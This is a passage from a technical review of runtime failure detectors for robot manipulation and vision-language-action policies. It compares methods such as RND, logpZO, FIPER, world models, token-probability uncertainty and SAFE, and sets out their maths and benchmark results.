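PCA-kmeans can represent several clouds without storing every embedding. It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and then uses k-means to group the compressed embeddings into clusters. Xu and colleagues use 64 clusters. The score is the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre. The method can miss a failure that differs from successes in a direction that PCA discarded because successes hardly vary along it.

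### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the distance with the error of a neural network. Researchers first used it to encourage learning agents to explore new situations. It has two networks that receive the same input. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f trains on successful episodes to reproduce the target's output, and the score is the remaining error:

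score = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor can learn them only from examples. Training makes the predictor's error small for familiar embeddings but doesn't ensure that the two networks agree elsewhere, so the error is usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

A predictor that is too small can't match the target network even on familiar embeddings, so Römer and colleagues use six layers for the predictor and four for the target. A predictor that generalised too well would match the target on unfamiliar embeddings too, so its error wouldn't distinguish them from familiar ones.

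Xu and colleagues use the squared error and also feed the predicted action chunk to both networks, so their version can react to an unusual action in a familiar scene. Neither version needs more than one action chunk from the policy.

### Carrying an embedding back to noise

Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses flow matching on observations instead of actions. During training, the algorithm pairs an embedding e with a noise sample z from a standard Gaussian distribution. A network v learns to output the velocity z − e at points (1 − u)·e + u·z on the line between them. At run time, the detector starts at a new embedding and follows the learned velocity from u = 0 to u = 1. It arrives at a point ẑ, and the score is

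score = ‖ẑ‖².

The flow should map familiar embeddings to points distributed like Gaussian noise, but it may map unfamiliar ones far from the origin. Suppose the embedding has one dimension and familiar values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ideal flow then maps e to (e − 5)/0.1. The score is the square of this result, so a value of 5.1 scores 1 and a value of 5.5 scores 25.

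The same flow could provide an ordinary likelihood of the embedding:

log p(e) = log p(ẑ) + ∫₀¹ div v(xᵤ, u) du,

where xᵤ is the point that the path has reached at u. The first term is −½‖ẑ‖² plus a constant, so it contains the same information as logpZO. The integral accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the path. The divergence is the sum of the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ over all dimensions, and an observation has 274 dimensions on the ring-and-peg task and 6,732 on a real task in which the robot cleans up a spill. An exact calculation needs all these derivatives at every point on the path, and the cheaper estimates from random samples are noisy.

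Xu and colleagues included the full likelihood, which they call lopO, in their comparison, but expected logpZO to work better because it avoids the integral. Leaving out the integral loses information about how densely familiar embeddings are packed around e.

A squared norm can also be abnormally low. In 274 dimensions, Gaussian noise has a squared norm of about 274, with a standard deviation of about 23. An unfamiliar embedding that landed near the origin would score far below any familiar one, and a detector with only an upper threshold would miss it. Ward and colleagues cite earlier findings that flow models can assign high likelihood to anomalous images because they capture correlations between nearby pixels better than image content.

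In their appendix, Xu and colleagues replace the whole path with a single step, ẑ = e + v(e, 0), and state that familiar embeddings then land close to Gaussian samples. This does not follow if embeddings and noise are paired at random. At u = 0 the network receives e but has no information about z, whose average is zero, so its best prediction of z − e is −e. An ideal network would therefore give ẑ = 0 for every familiar embedding. The one-step score can still work, but more like RND. It is high where the network fails to output −e, the answer it learned on familiar inputs.

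### Nine scores in FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. Besides logpZO, lopO, RND and PCA-kmeans, they tested two networks that estimate their own uncertainty, a measure of how much the flow path from embedding to noise bends, the smoothness of the predicted actions, and STAC. Every score except STAC used a functional conformal band with α = 5%.

The simulated tests used the same eight Robomimic settings as the trial of the band on STAC. In half of them, the camera moved up by 10 cm during the episode. For flow-matching policies, each setting had 1,000 or 2,000 test episodes. In the hardware tests, two robot arms had to fold a towel or clean up a spill, with at most 50 test episodes per setting. The conditions included a crumpled towel, a person pulling at the towel, and a towel of an unfamiliar colour.

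With the best failure score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. A user would have to choose one score without knowing which works best in each setting, so their accuracy would be somewhat lower.

The next table shows how often each score ranked in the top three, or first, in balanced or weighted accuracy. The simulated comparisons cover the flow-matching policies.

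| Score | Top three in simulation (of 16) | Best in simulation | Top three on hardware (of 12) | Best on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The paper gives both nine and ten as the number of simulation comparisons in which logpZO ranked first. On either count, logpZO was the most consistent score. However, half of the comparisons use weighted accuracy, which favours sensitive detectors when the policy usually succeeds. On the ring-and-peg task, where the policy succeeded in 90% of normal episodes, a detector that always raised an alarm would have a weighted accuracy of 90%. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO did particularly well on this measure, while RND was better balanced between failures and successes.

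The hardware results are also less certain than the simulated ones. One test set of 20 episodes contained only two failures, so missing one would lower the share of failures flagged by 50 percentage points.

In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarms coincide with visible events. The logpZO score jumps when the ring slips out of the gripper, when two arms drop a hammer while passing it between them, and when an arm fails to complete a fold.

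### Unfamiliar episodes that succeed

Römer and colleagues examined the difference between unfamiliarity and failure by sorting episodes into four groups. On their block-sorting task, they changed the size of the blocks and the position of the target boxes in 300 of 400 test episodes. The reported success rates imply these counts:

| Conditions | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89 | 11 |
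| Altered | 171 | 129 |

A detector that recognised the altered conditions perfectly would flag 129 of the 140 failures (92%), but also 171 of the 260 successes (66%), giving a balanced accuracy of only 63%. The same calculation gives 59% for the block-stacking task and 56% for PushT. A detector can therefore get better at recognising altered conditions without getting better at predicting failure.

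A useful score must be lower for successes under altered conditions than for failures under familiar ones. Römer and colleagues found that RND on embeddings separated the averages of these two groups more clearly than logpZO or PCA-kmeans. They suggest that the policy's embeddings change most in ways that affect its actions.

Despite the clearer separation, RND had a balanced accuracy of 67% over five tasks, compared with 69% for logpZO. It flagged 89% of failures but also raised an alarm in 55% of successes. RND did no better in a later study of policies trained for many tasks. Using a constant threshold set at α = 10%, Römer and colleagues found that it avoided false alarms in only 39.8% of real-world successes.

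### Requiring an unfamiliar observation and an uncertain action

FIPER uses random network distillation (RND) on embeddings to score how unfamiliar an observation is, and computes the entropy of the policy's action chunks as a second score. It sums each score over a window of recent predictions because policies can often recover from a brief unfamiliar observation. FIPER raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds, so an unfamiliar scene does not trigger one if action-chunk entropy stays low.

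This AND rule keeps the false-alarm limit of a single score, whereas an OR rule, under which either score can trigger the alarm, adds the two limits. If O and A are the events that the observation score and the action score cross their thresholds in a new successful episode, then

P(O and A) ≤ α, but P(O or A) ≤ P(O) + P(A) ≤ 2α.

Suppose α = 5% and each of the two scores crosses its threshold in 5 of 100 successful episodes. If these are ten different episodes, the OR rule raises ten false alarms and the AND rule raises none. If both scores cross in the same five episodes, the OR rule raises five false alarms and the AND rule raises at most five.

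The AND rule misses every failure that either score misses. With constant thresholds, FIPER flagged 59% of failures with the AND rule and 93% with the OR rule. Römer and colleagues still prefer the AND rule because the OR rule interrupted most of the successful episodes, but they suggest the OR rule for robots whose failures could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

The main comparison covers the same five tasks and values of α as the earlier figures for entropy and STAC, and each detector uses the window and threshold type that suited it best:

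| Detector | Failures flagged | Successes with an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 0.69 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 0.68 |
| RND on embeddings alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 |
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 0.61 |

The table shows FIPER's results with the per-step threshold. With the conformal band, FIPER has the same false-alarm rate as logpZO, which makes the comparison more informative. FIPER then flagged 72% of failures and logpZO 55%. However, Römer and colleagues trained logpZO on only 10 or 50 successful episodes per task, whereas Xu and colleagues trained it on the policy's demonstrations. A flow model may need more data than RND to learn which embeddings are familiar.

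The AND rule's benefit also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Compared with entropy alone, the rule reduced false alarms from 40% to 7% on the chair-pushing task and from 36% to 30% on rope folding. On the three simulated tasks, it reduced them by only one to three percentage points, apparently because the observation score exceeded its threshold in nearly all the episodes in which the entropy did. Most of the average gain therefore comes from chair pushing, a real task with 20 test episodes.

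### World models that predict what the camera should show

All the scores so far use one observation at a time, or a very short history, so they can miss a failure such as a frozen camera. Each repeated image looks normal, but the image should have changed because the arm is moving. A world model can detect the mismatch because it predicts future observations from past observations and actions. If it is trained only on successful attempts, a large difference between its prediction and the next image suggests that something has gone wrong.

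*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a world model that predicts changes in a graph of the scene's objects rather than images, and the prediction error is the failure score. Its threshold is set the same way as the functional band, except that the quantile has no finite-sample correction, so the paper describes the false-alarm level as approximate.

Ward and colleagues built a world model for a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. A pretrained image encoder, NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, compresses the images from the gripper cameras. A small network with about 570,000 parameters then predicts the next embedding from recent images, joint states and actions. For each number in that embedding, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers tested two failure scores: the average standard deviation (the model's uncertainty) and the difference between the predicted and actual embeddings.

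They had 83 successful episodes for training and validation, 7 for calibration and 7 for testing, plus 9 failures, most of them dropped cables. A technician steered the robot remotely in all of them, so the study does not test the detector on a learned policy. The results are averages over 32 random splits of the held-out successes, with α = 15%:

| Score | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Overall accuracy |
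|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| logpZO | 91.3% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| World-model prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Distance to nearest stored embedding | 55.2% | 80.7% | 66.4% |

The three leading scores are too close to rank. Each of the nine failures accounts for 11 percentage points, so the shares of failures flagged by these scores differ by less than one episode. The much lower result for the nearest-neighbour distance is harder to explain by chance.

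In one failed episode, the uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable and returned to normal after the cable had fallen out of view, so a detector that ignored everything before that point would have missed the failure. The uncertainty also rose during cable-grasping attempts that the operator stopped without harm, probably because the training data contained few such attempts.

### A world model for surgical tasks

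FoMo-FD, the detector of Huang and colleagues, computes its score much as logpZO does, by using a flow to map an embedding back to noise and taking the squared norm of the result. Its flow also takes as input the embeddings of four earlier images and the four actions commanded since then. The score is therefore high when the current image is an unlikely result of those actions, even if the image is familiar.

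Huang and colleagues tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful episodes, with each camera monitored separately. The failures covered 20 types, including slipping needles, misplaced instruments and simulated blood on the lens. An alarm counted as a detection only if the score exceeded the threshold after the failure had begun. All the scores in the table used constant thresholds from the same 19 successes per task:

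| Score | Failures flagged, wrist camera | Successes with an alarm, wrist camera | Failures flagged, fixed camera | Successes with an alarm, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| FoMo-FD without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| World-model prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
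| World-model uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

FoMo-FD's advantage depends on the camera. The wrist camera gives a close view of the instrument tip, where most of these failures happen. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD flagged about as many failures as logpZO.

Including actions helped detect a frozen camera, one of the 20 failure types. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD flagged 9 of 10 such episodes, while the version without actions flagged 2 and logpZO flagged 1. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check would be enough for a fault this simple. Gradual changes are more important to detect. When the instrument drifted sideways while carrying a ring, FoMo-FD flagged all 20 episodes and logpZO flagged none.

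Model uncertainty was the best failure score in the data centre tests and the worst in the surgical tests. Ward and colleagues trained their model to output uncertainty as a standard deviation, whereas Huang and colleagues measured the spread of 16 sampled predictions. Huang and colleagues point out that uncertainty describes the forecast and doesn't use the image that follows. The model may have been confident that a needle would stay in place just before it slipped. The surgical comparison includes many more failures, but it doesn't show that a directly trained uncertainty estimate would do as badly.

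The researchers induced 230 of the surgical failures, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue, and the other 90 occurred naturally. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD flagged 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the natural ones. The rate for natural failures is probably a better guide to how it would perform in use.

A world model can also adapt to an abnormal scene. If an episode starts with the needle in an unfamiliar place, the earlier images already show it there, so the next image matches the model's prediction. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD flagged only 3 of 20 such episodes, whereas logpZO, which doesn't use earlier images, flagged 19. Huang and colleagues therefore tried raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold. When they counted only steps with both scores available, this increased the share of failures flagged with the fixed camera to 64.1%, with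 no false alarms in the 80 successes.

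## Token probabilities and model uncertainty in vision-language-action models

An autoregressive VLA computes a probability for every action token it outputs. A detector can turn these probabilities into a failure score without drawing extra samples or learning which observations are familiar. Researchers use the same kind of score to look for wrong answers from language models. On robots, simple formulas for computing the score have worked poorly, although the probabilities contain information about failure.

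### From actions to tokens

OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per action: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. For each dimension, the network computes a number zₖ for every bin k and converts these numbers into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The robot then uses the most probable bin in each dimension.

Pi-0-FAST uses a discrete cosine transform to express each chunk of actions as a sum of slow and fast waves, and its tokens encode the strength of each wave. One token can therefore affect many actions in the chunk, so a low token probability doesn't show which movement is uncertain.

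In both cases, the network learns to predict the token that matches the operator's recorded action. A token's probability therefore estimates how often an operator would have taken that action in that situation. It is only indirectly linked to the episode's success, because policies tend both to assign high probabilities and to succeed in situations that the demonstrations cover well.

### An uncertain gripper among seven tokens

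Let pᵢ be the probability of the chosen token i, and let Hᵢ = −Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ be the entropy over all its bins. The usual scores for an action with n tokens are

- the maximum negative log-probability, maxᵢ (−ln pᵢ);
- the average negative log-probability, (1/n) Σᵢ (−ln pᵢ);
- the maximum or average of the entropies Hᵢ.

Suppose OpenVLA controls the arm that picks up the ring. During the approach, each of the six motion tokens has a probability of 0.6 and the gripper token has 0.99. At the ring, each motion token has a probability of 0.8, but "open" and "close" are equally likely for the gripper token. To calculate the entropies, assume that each token's remaining probability is all in one other bin.

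| Moment | Average −ln p | Maximum −ln p | Average entropy | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the ring | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Closing on the ring | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Both averages are lower at the ring, where the grasp is about as likely to fail as to succeed, because six fairly certain motion tokens outweigh one uncertain gripper token. The maximum negative log-probability identifies the gripper token as the uncertain one. But it would also do so while the arm moved with an empty gripper, when opening or closing the gripper makes no difference. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that if operators opened and closed an empty gripper at random, a policy that imitated them perfectly would be uncertain about the gripper token in every successful episode.

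### Results close to chance

*SAFE* tested these scores on LIBERO-10 tasks held out from detector training. Their ROC-AUC was 50 to 54% for OpenVLA and 58 to 69% for pi-0-FAST. SAFE's own detector, trained on the policy's internal activations, reached 72 to 73% for OpenVLA and 80 to 84% for pi-0-FAST.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues repeated the test with 21 random divisions of the tasks instead of three, and added recordings of pi-0-FAST on a real Franka arm:

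| Score | OpenVLA, *SAFE* | OpenVLA, repeat | pi-0-FAST, *SAFE* | pi-0-FAST, repeat | pi-0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum −ln p | 53.8% | 55.8% | 69.4% | 63.5% | 46.6% |
| Average −ln p | 51.6% | 48.1% | 58.0% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| Average entropy | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.6% | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Only the maximum for pi-0-FAST in simulation is well above chance in both tests. Its results had a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points across the 21 divisions, so its usefulness depends heavily on the tasks.

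### Possible reasons

A token's probability may be split between bins because several actions are equally good. For example, if there are two valid grasps, the probability for the sideways token splits between two bins. The probability may also split when an action lies near the edge between two neighbouring bins. Each bin may then get a probability of 0.5, although the resulting movements are almost the same.

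*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared OpenVLA's first action under the original instruction with those under 20 rewordings. On three LIBERO suites, all six motion tokens matched in only 10 to 43% of cases. Counting neighbouring bins as a match raised each figure by only about three percentage points, so most of the differences were larger than one bin. This suggests that competition between neighbouring bins is a small part of the problem. The results fit better with the idea that many first movements are acceptable, but the robot never carried out the alternative actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked.

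A third explanation is that a policy can assign a high probability to a wrong action. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's token probabilities through whole episodes. The gap in these probabilities between successful and failed episodes was usually largest around the halfway point and closed towards the end. After a failure that the robot cannot undo, the next movement may still be easy to predict. For example, if an arm drops a ring and then returns, the policy can assign high token probabilities at every step of the return.

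Much of the weakness also comes from the formulas, which reduce the probabilities to averages or maxima. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues gave a small recurrent network the ten highest probabilities in each of OpenVLA's seven action dimensions and trained it on labelled successes and failures. On held-out tasks, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 72%, as high as SAFE's detector. The probabilities therefore contained a useful signal that the averages and maxima mostly lost. However, the network needs failed episodes for training, so it loses the main attraction of the simpler scores, which need no training beyond the policy's own.

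### Calibrated confidence and ranking

In forecasting, calibration has a different meaning: stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A confidence C is calibrated if

P(success | C = c) = c for every c,

so that the robot succeeds in 80% of the episodes in which its confidence is 80%.

To detect failures, a score only has to rank failed episodes above successful ones. If every failure scores 0.02 and every success 0.01, the ROC-AUC is perfect and a conformal threshold can separate the two groups, but neither score is a sensible estimate of the probability of failure. A policy that succeeds in 70% of episodes and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ROC-AUC is 50% because every episode gets the same confidence. A user needs calibrated confidence to decide, for example, whether a 20% risk of breaking a glass justifies calling an operator.

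The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and it splits into two parts:

Brier = E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)],

where η is the actual success rate among episodes with confidence C. The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small if the confidence sorts episodes into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

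Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of four token-based VLAs on LIBERO, including compressed versions of OpenVLA, in 22 combinations of model and task suite with 500 episodes each. They defined confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement. For OpenVLA, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 6 percentage points on the Object suite, where it succeeded in 88% of episodes, and 38 points on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 53%.

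The gap on Object can be small even if token confidence doesn't show which episodes will fail, because a high average token probability can match a high success rate. A forecaster who always stated the suite's true success rate p would have a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.106 for Object. OpenVLA's token confidence scored slightly worse, at 0.108. The constant forecast is better in all 22 combinations, although it requires knowing the success rate beforehand.

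Zollo and Zemel propose two corrections. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot acts only on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's gap on the Spatial suite from 8.8 to 5.3 points. Its Brier score fell only from 0.150 to 0.145, still slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.142. The method needs 20 additional predictions, which a GPU can compute in parallel.

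The second correction applies Platt scaling to each action dimension. It replaces the token probability p_d in dimension d with σ(α_d·p_d + β_d), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then averages over the dimensions. The researchers fitted α_d and β_d on 100 labelled episodes and tested the correction on 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Scaling each dimension separately gave consistently smaller gaps than applying one correction to the average, since some dimensions had up to twice the calibration error of others. All these tests used simulated tasks on which the policies had been fine-tuned, so they do not show how the corrections work in unfamiliar conditions.

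### Linking each prediction to the next

During an episode, the ideal confidence at step t is the probability of final success given everything observed so far, hₜ. In reinforcement learning, this probability is called the value function, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that it minimises the expected Brier score at every step. They therefore train their predictor f with temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating value functions.

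The usual training method compares the prediction at every step with the final label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Temporal-difference learning uses the label only at the last step T. At earlier steps, the target is the prediction one step later:

loss = Σ_{t<T} [f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁)]² + [f(h_T) − y]².

Here f⁻ is a slightly older copy of the network, used so that the targets don't change at every update. Over many updates, information about the outcome spreads from the last step to the first.

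Suppose the robot grasps the ring firmly in ten training episodes and eight of them succeed. In two of the ten, it approached from an unusual angle, and one of those two failed. Training on final labels gives the unusual approach a 50% chance of success, based on two episodes. Temporal-difference learning gives it 80%, based on all ten, because the unusual approach led to a firm grasp just as the usual one did. The second estimate is usually more reliable, but it is too optimistic if the unusual angle leaves the ring badly seated in a way the predictor's input doesn't reveal.

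The table compares the two training methods for recurrent networks that receive only token probabilities or logits. All results are for held-out tasks, averaged over the 21 divisions. The last column is the Brier score of always forecasting the policy's overall success rate, calculated from the reported rates.

| Policy and test | ROC-AUC, final labels | ROC-AUC, temporal difference | Brier, final labels | Brier, temporal difference | Brier, constant |
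|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 67.1% | 73.0% | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.25 |
| pi-0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.24 |
| pi-0-FAST, real Franka arm | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.25 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 54.4% | 70.2% | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.09 |

Temporal-difference learning improved the Brier score in every row. The gains in ROC-AUC are large relative to the standard deviations across divisions, which range from 4 to 13 points, only for UniVLA and perhaps for OpenVLA on the real arm. UniVLA succeeds in 91% of episodes, and even its improved predictor has a worse Brier score than the constant forecast.

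Better calibration can also come with worse ranking. With the same loss, a recurrent version of SAFE's detector for OpenVLA improved its Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218, but its ROC-AUC fell from 69% to 65%. Part of this may come from tuning, because the researchers chose settings by Brier score for the new loss and by ROC-AUC for the old one.

The method adds little computation. For OpenVLA, the predictor has about 480,000 parameters and took 97 seconds to train, compared with 73 seconds for training on final labels. During an episode, it runs once per step alongside the much larger policy. The method still needs labelled failures, and each LIBERO-10 split had 210 training episodes.

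### Perturbing a pretrained policy

Flow-matching VLAs such as pi-0.5 have no token probabilities to score, and an ensemble like that of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues is expensive. Lee and Har create a makeshift ensemble by adding random changes to the weights of one trained policy. For a weight matrix W with d inputs, the altered version is

W′ = W + (σ/√d)·A·Bᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices of random Gaussian numbers, each with 64 columns, and σ sets the size of the change. Storing A and B takes far less memory than storing a full matrix of changes.

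The detector compares the original policy with four altered versions. All five start from the same flow-matching noise, so their action chunks differ only because their weights differ. The failure score is the variance of the predicted actions across the five versions, averaged over the chunk, the action dimensions and the last five predictions. The robot always executes the original policy's actions.

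Lee and Har alter the part of pi-0.5 that processes images and instructions, before the flow-matching part generates motion. This may let the detector find errors that repeated action samples share. In one simulated episode, the plate had moved from its position in the training data, but the policy picked up a bowl and put it in the plate's old position. The detector's score crossed its threshold before the failure.

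The method was compared with four other scores in 6,000 LIBERO-PRO episodes. It was also tested on a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box and then had to handle a black one. This test included 30 successful and 20 failed attempts.

| Score | ROC-AUC, LIBERO-PRO | Balanced accuracy, LIBERO-PRO | ROC-AUC, black cup | Balanced accuracy, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 86.6% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 82.5% |
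| Action-chunk entropy | 84.3% | 70.6% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Variance of sampled chunks | 81.4% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| RND | 73.6% | 63.0% | 94.8% | 90.8% |
| PCA-kmeans | 62.5% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 73.3% |

Weight perturbation had a higher ROC-AUC than the variance of sampled chunks in all 12 simulated suites. Its ROC-AUC was higher than that of action-chunk entropy in six suites and lower in the other six, which included all three based on LIBERO-10. Its lowest ROC-AUC was 64%, when objects moved in the Object suite.

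The simulated values are not comparable with those for token probabilities. Lee and Har use the highest score from the whole episode, which makes failures easier to detect because failed episodes usually last longer. Both *SAFE* and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this by counting only as many steps as there are in the task's shortest episode.

Lee and Har call the method training-free, but choosing σ requires labelled failures. The best value was 0.6 for pi-0.5 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where they chose it using 20 successes and 10 failures. On that tuning set, σ = 0.3 gave a ROC-AUC of only 40%, worse than chance. This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about the Bayesian interpretation. The random changes measure how strongly the actions react to the weights, but their size and direction do not come from the training data.

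Each prediction needs four additional runs of the altered policy. A single altered version gives an average ROC-AUC of 85.2%, so one extra run provides most of the benefit. Lee and Har report no running times.

### Measuring coverage in a single policy

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, leave the weights unchanged and estimate how well the training demonstrations cover the current observation. Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known data. If z is the new embedding and Z the stored embeddings from the demonstrations, then

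u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)·(K + λI)⁻¹·k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²).

The matrix K contains the similarities between stored embeddings, ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ is a small constant. With one stored embedding and λ = 0.001, u is about 0.001 at that embedding, 0.75 where the similarity has fallen to 0.5, and nearly 1 far away. When there are many stored embeddings, the matrix inverse keeps near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence.

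Setting up the score requires one pass over the demonstrations and one matrix factorisation, but no failed episodes or gradient training. Keller and colleagues tested it on SmolVLA, a flow-matching VLA. One version of the score uses embeddings from the vision-language part. Another uses the motion-generating part and needs nine extra flow steps from a fixed noise sample.

The main baseline was an ensemble of two policies, whose scores included one based on velocity disagreement. On LIBERO-10, the new scores did about as well as the ensemble at ranking tasks by failure rate, choosing new demonstrations, and choosing which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. The version based on the vision-language part computed its score up to about 50 times faster than the ensemble, and its set-up was up to about 44 times faster per round of fine-tuning.

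These decisions are mostly made before an episode starts, so the results provide little evidence about alarms during one. Keller and colleagues also found that scores do well in the LIBERO-10 comparison mainly by recognising which tasks have little training data. Within a task, chance differences in execution make it hard to tell whether a score has identified the harder starting situations.

They therefore altered the camera images, instructions and robot states separately. Scores computed for each input before the network combines the inputs could identify which one was unfamiliar. Scores computed afterward could also detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs, such as an instruction and a scene that each appeared in training but never together.

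## Detectors trained on labelled failures

Scores based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity measure failure only indirectly. A developer with recordings of failed episodes can instead train a small classifier to distinguish them from successful ones. The classifier's output is then the score, and the developer can still set the threshold using successful episodes alone.

Using failures to fit the score doesn't affect the rank proof, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The calibration episodes must still not be used to train the detector or choose its settings. *SAFE* doesn't quite meet this condition, because it uses the same held-out episodes to choose the detector's settings and to calibrate its threshold. *SAFE* also says that an alarm declares a failure with nominal confidence 1 − α, which confuses P(alarm | success) with P(failure | alarm).

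There is still no guarantee on how many failures the detector misses. A classifier trained only on slips may learn to react to an empty gripper and miss a smooth placement of the wrong ring, so how well it recognises new kinds of failure has to be tested experimentally.

### How SAFE computes its score

SAFE takes its input from the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts its internal vectors into token probabilities or a flow-matching velocity. Each prediction produces many of these vectors. OpenVLA has one per action token, and pi-0 has one per future action at each flow step. SAFE reduces them to a single vector eₜ, for example by averaging them or keeping only the last.

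One version of the detector applies a two-layer network g to each vector separately and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ again keeps each output between 0 and 1. This version is called SAFE-MLP, after the multi-layer perceptron it uses. For an episode with T predictions, its training loss is

Σₜ (t − sₜ) if the episode failed, and Σₜ sₜ if it succeeded.

The score sₜ can't exceed t, so the loss pushes every output towards 1 in failed episodes and towards 0 in successful ones. Each output also enters all later sums. Rearranging the loss for a failed episode gives

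Σₜ (T − t + 1) · (1 − σ(g(eₜ))).

In an episode with 100 predictions, the first therefore has a weight of 100 and the last has a weight of 1. The loss gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when a robot that later fails is most likely to be doing well.

The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network that carries information from one prediction to the next. It outputs a single value between 0 and 1 and trains with the cross-entropy loss,

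−Σₜ [y·log sₜ + (1 − y)·log(1 − sₜ)],

where y is 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a successful one. The formula printed in *SAFE* lacks the minus sign, without which training would reward wrong answers.

Both versions give the rarer outcome a larger weight, so that a policy's many successes don't outweigh its few failures. Training usually takes less than a minute on one GPU. At run time, the detector adds less than 1 millisecond per prediction, which is under 1% of the computing time of pi-0 or pi-0-FAST.

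### The "failure zone" plot

The idea behind SAFE came from a plot of pi-0-FAST's internal vectors on LIBERO-10. The researchers made the plot with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and coloured each point by whether the episode succeeded or failed. Steps from failed episodes of different tasks lay together in one region, which the paper calls the failure zone. In one episode, the vectors moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

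t-SNE received no outcome labels, so the grouping must come from the vectors themselves. But a two-dimensional plot distorts most distances, so the size of a group or the gap between two groups means little. Points that overlap in the plot may also be easy to separate in the original space.

The plot also doesn't show why the points group together. According to *SAFE*, pi-0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO when its actions become unstable and move the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. These episodes would produce similar images in any task, so the zone may reflect this one kind of failure rather than failure in general. Failed episodes also run until the time limit, so some of their points come from after every successful episode had ended.

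OpenVLA tends to freeze in various positions, and in its plot the failed steps form small scattered groups instead of one zone. SAFE still detects many of OpenVLA's failures on new tasks. For pi-0-FAST on a real robot, the plot shows no clear separation, and detection on new tasks is much weaker.

### SAFE on held-out tasks

For each policy on LIBERO-10, the researchers recorded 50 episodes of each of the ten tasks. They held out three tasks and trained on 60% of the episodes from the other seven. SimplerEnv has two robots with four tasks each, and they held out one task per robot. They also ran pi-0-FAST on a real Franka arm until they had 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and held out three of those tasks. The table shows the ROC-AUC on held-out tasks, averaged over three random splits in simulation and five on the real robot.

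| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | pi-0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | pi-0, LIBERO-10 | pi-0, SimplerEnv | Simulation average | pi-0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 64.2% |
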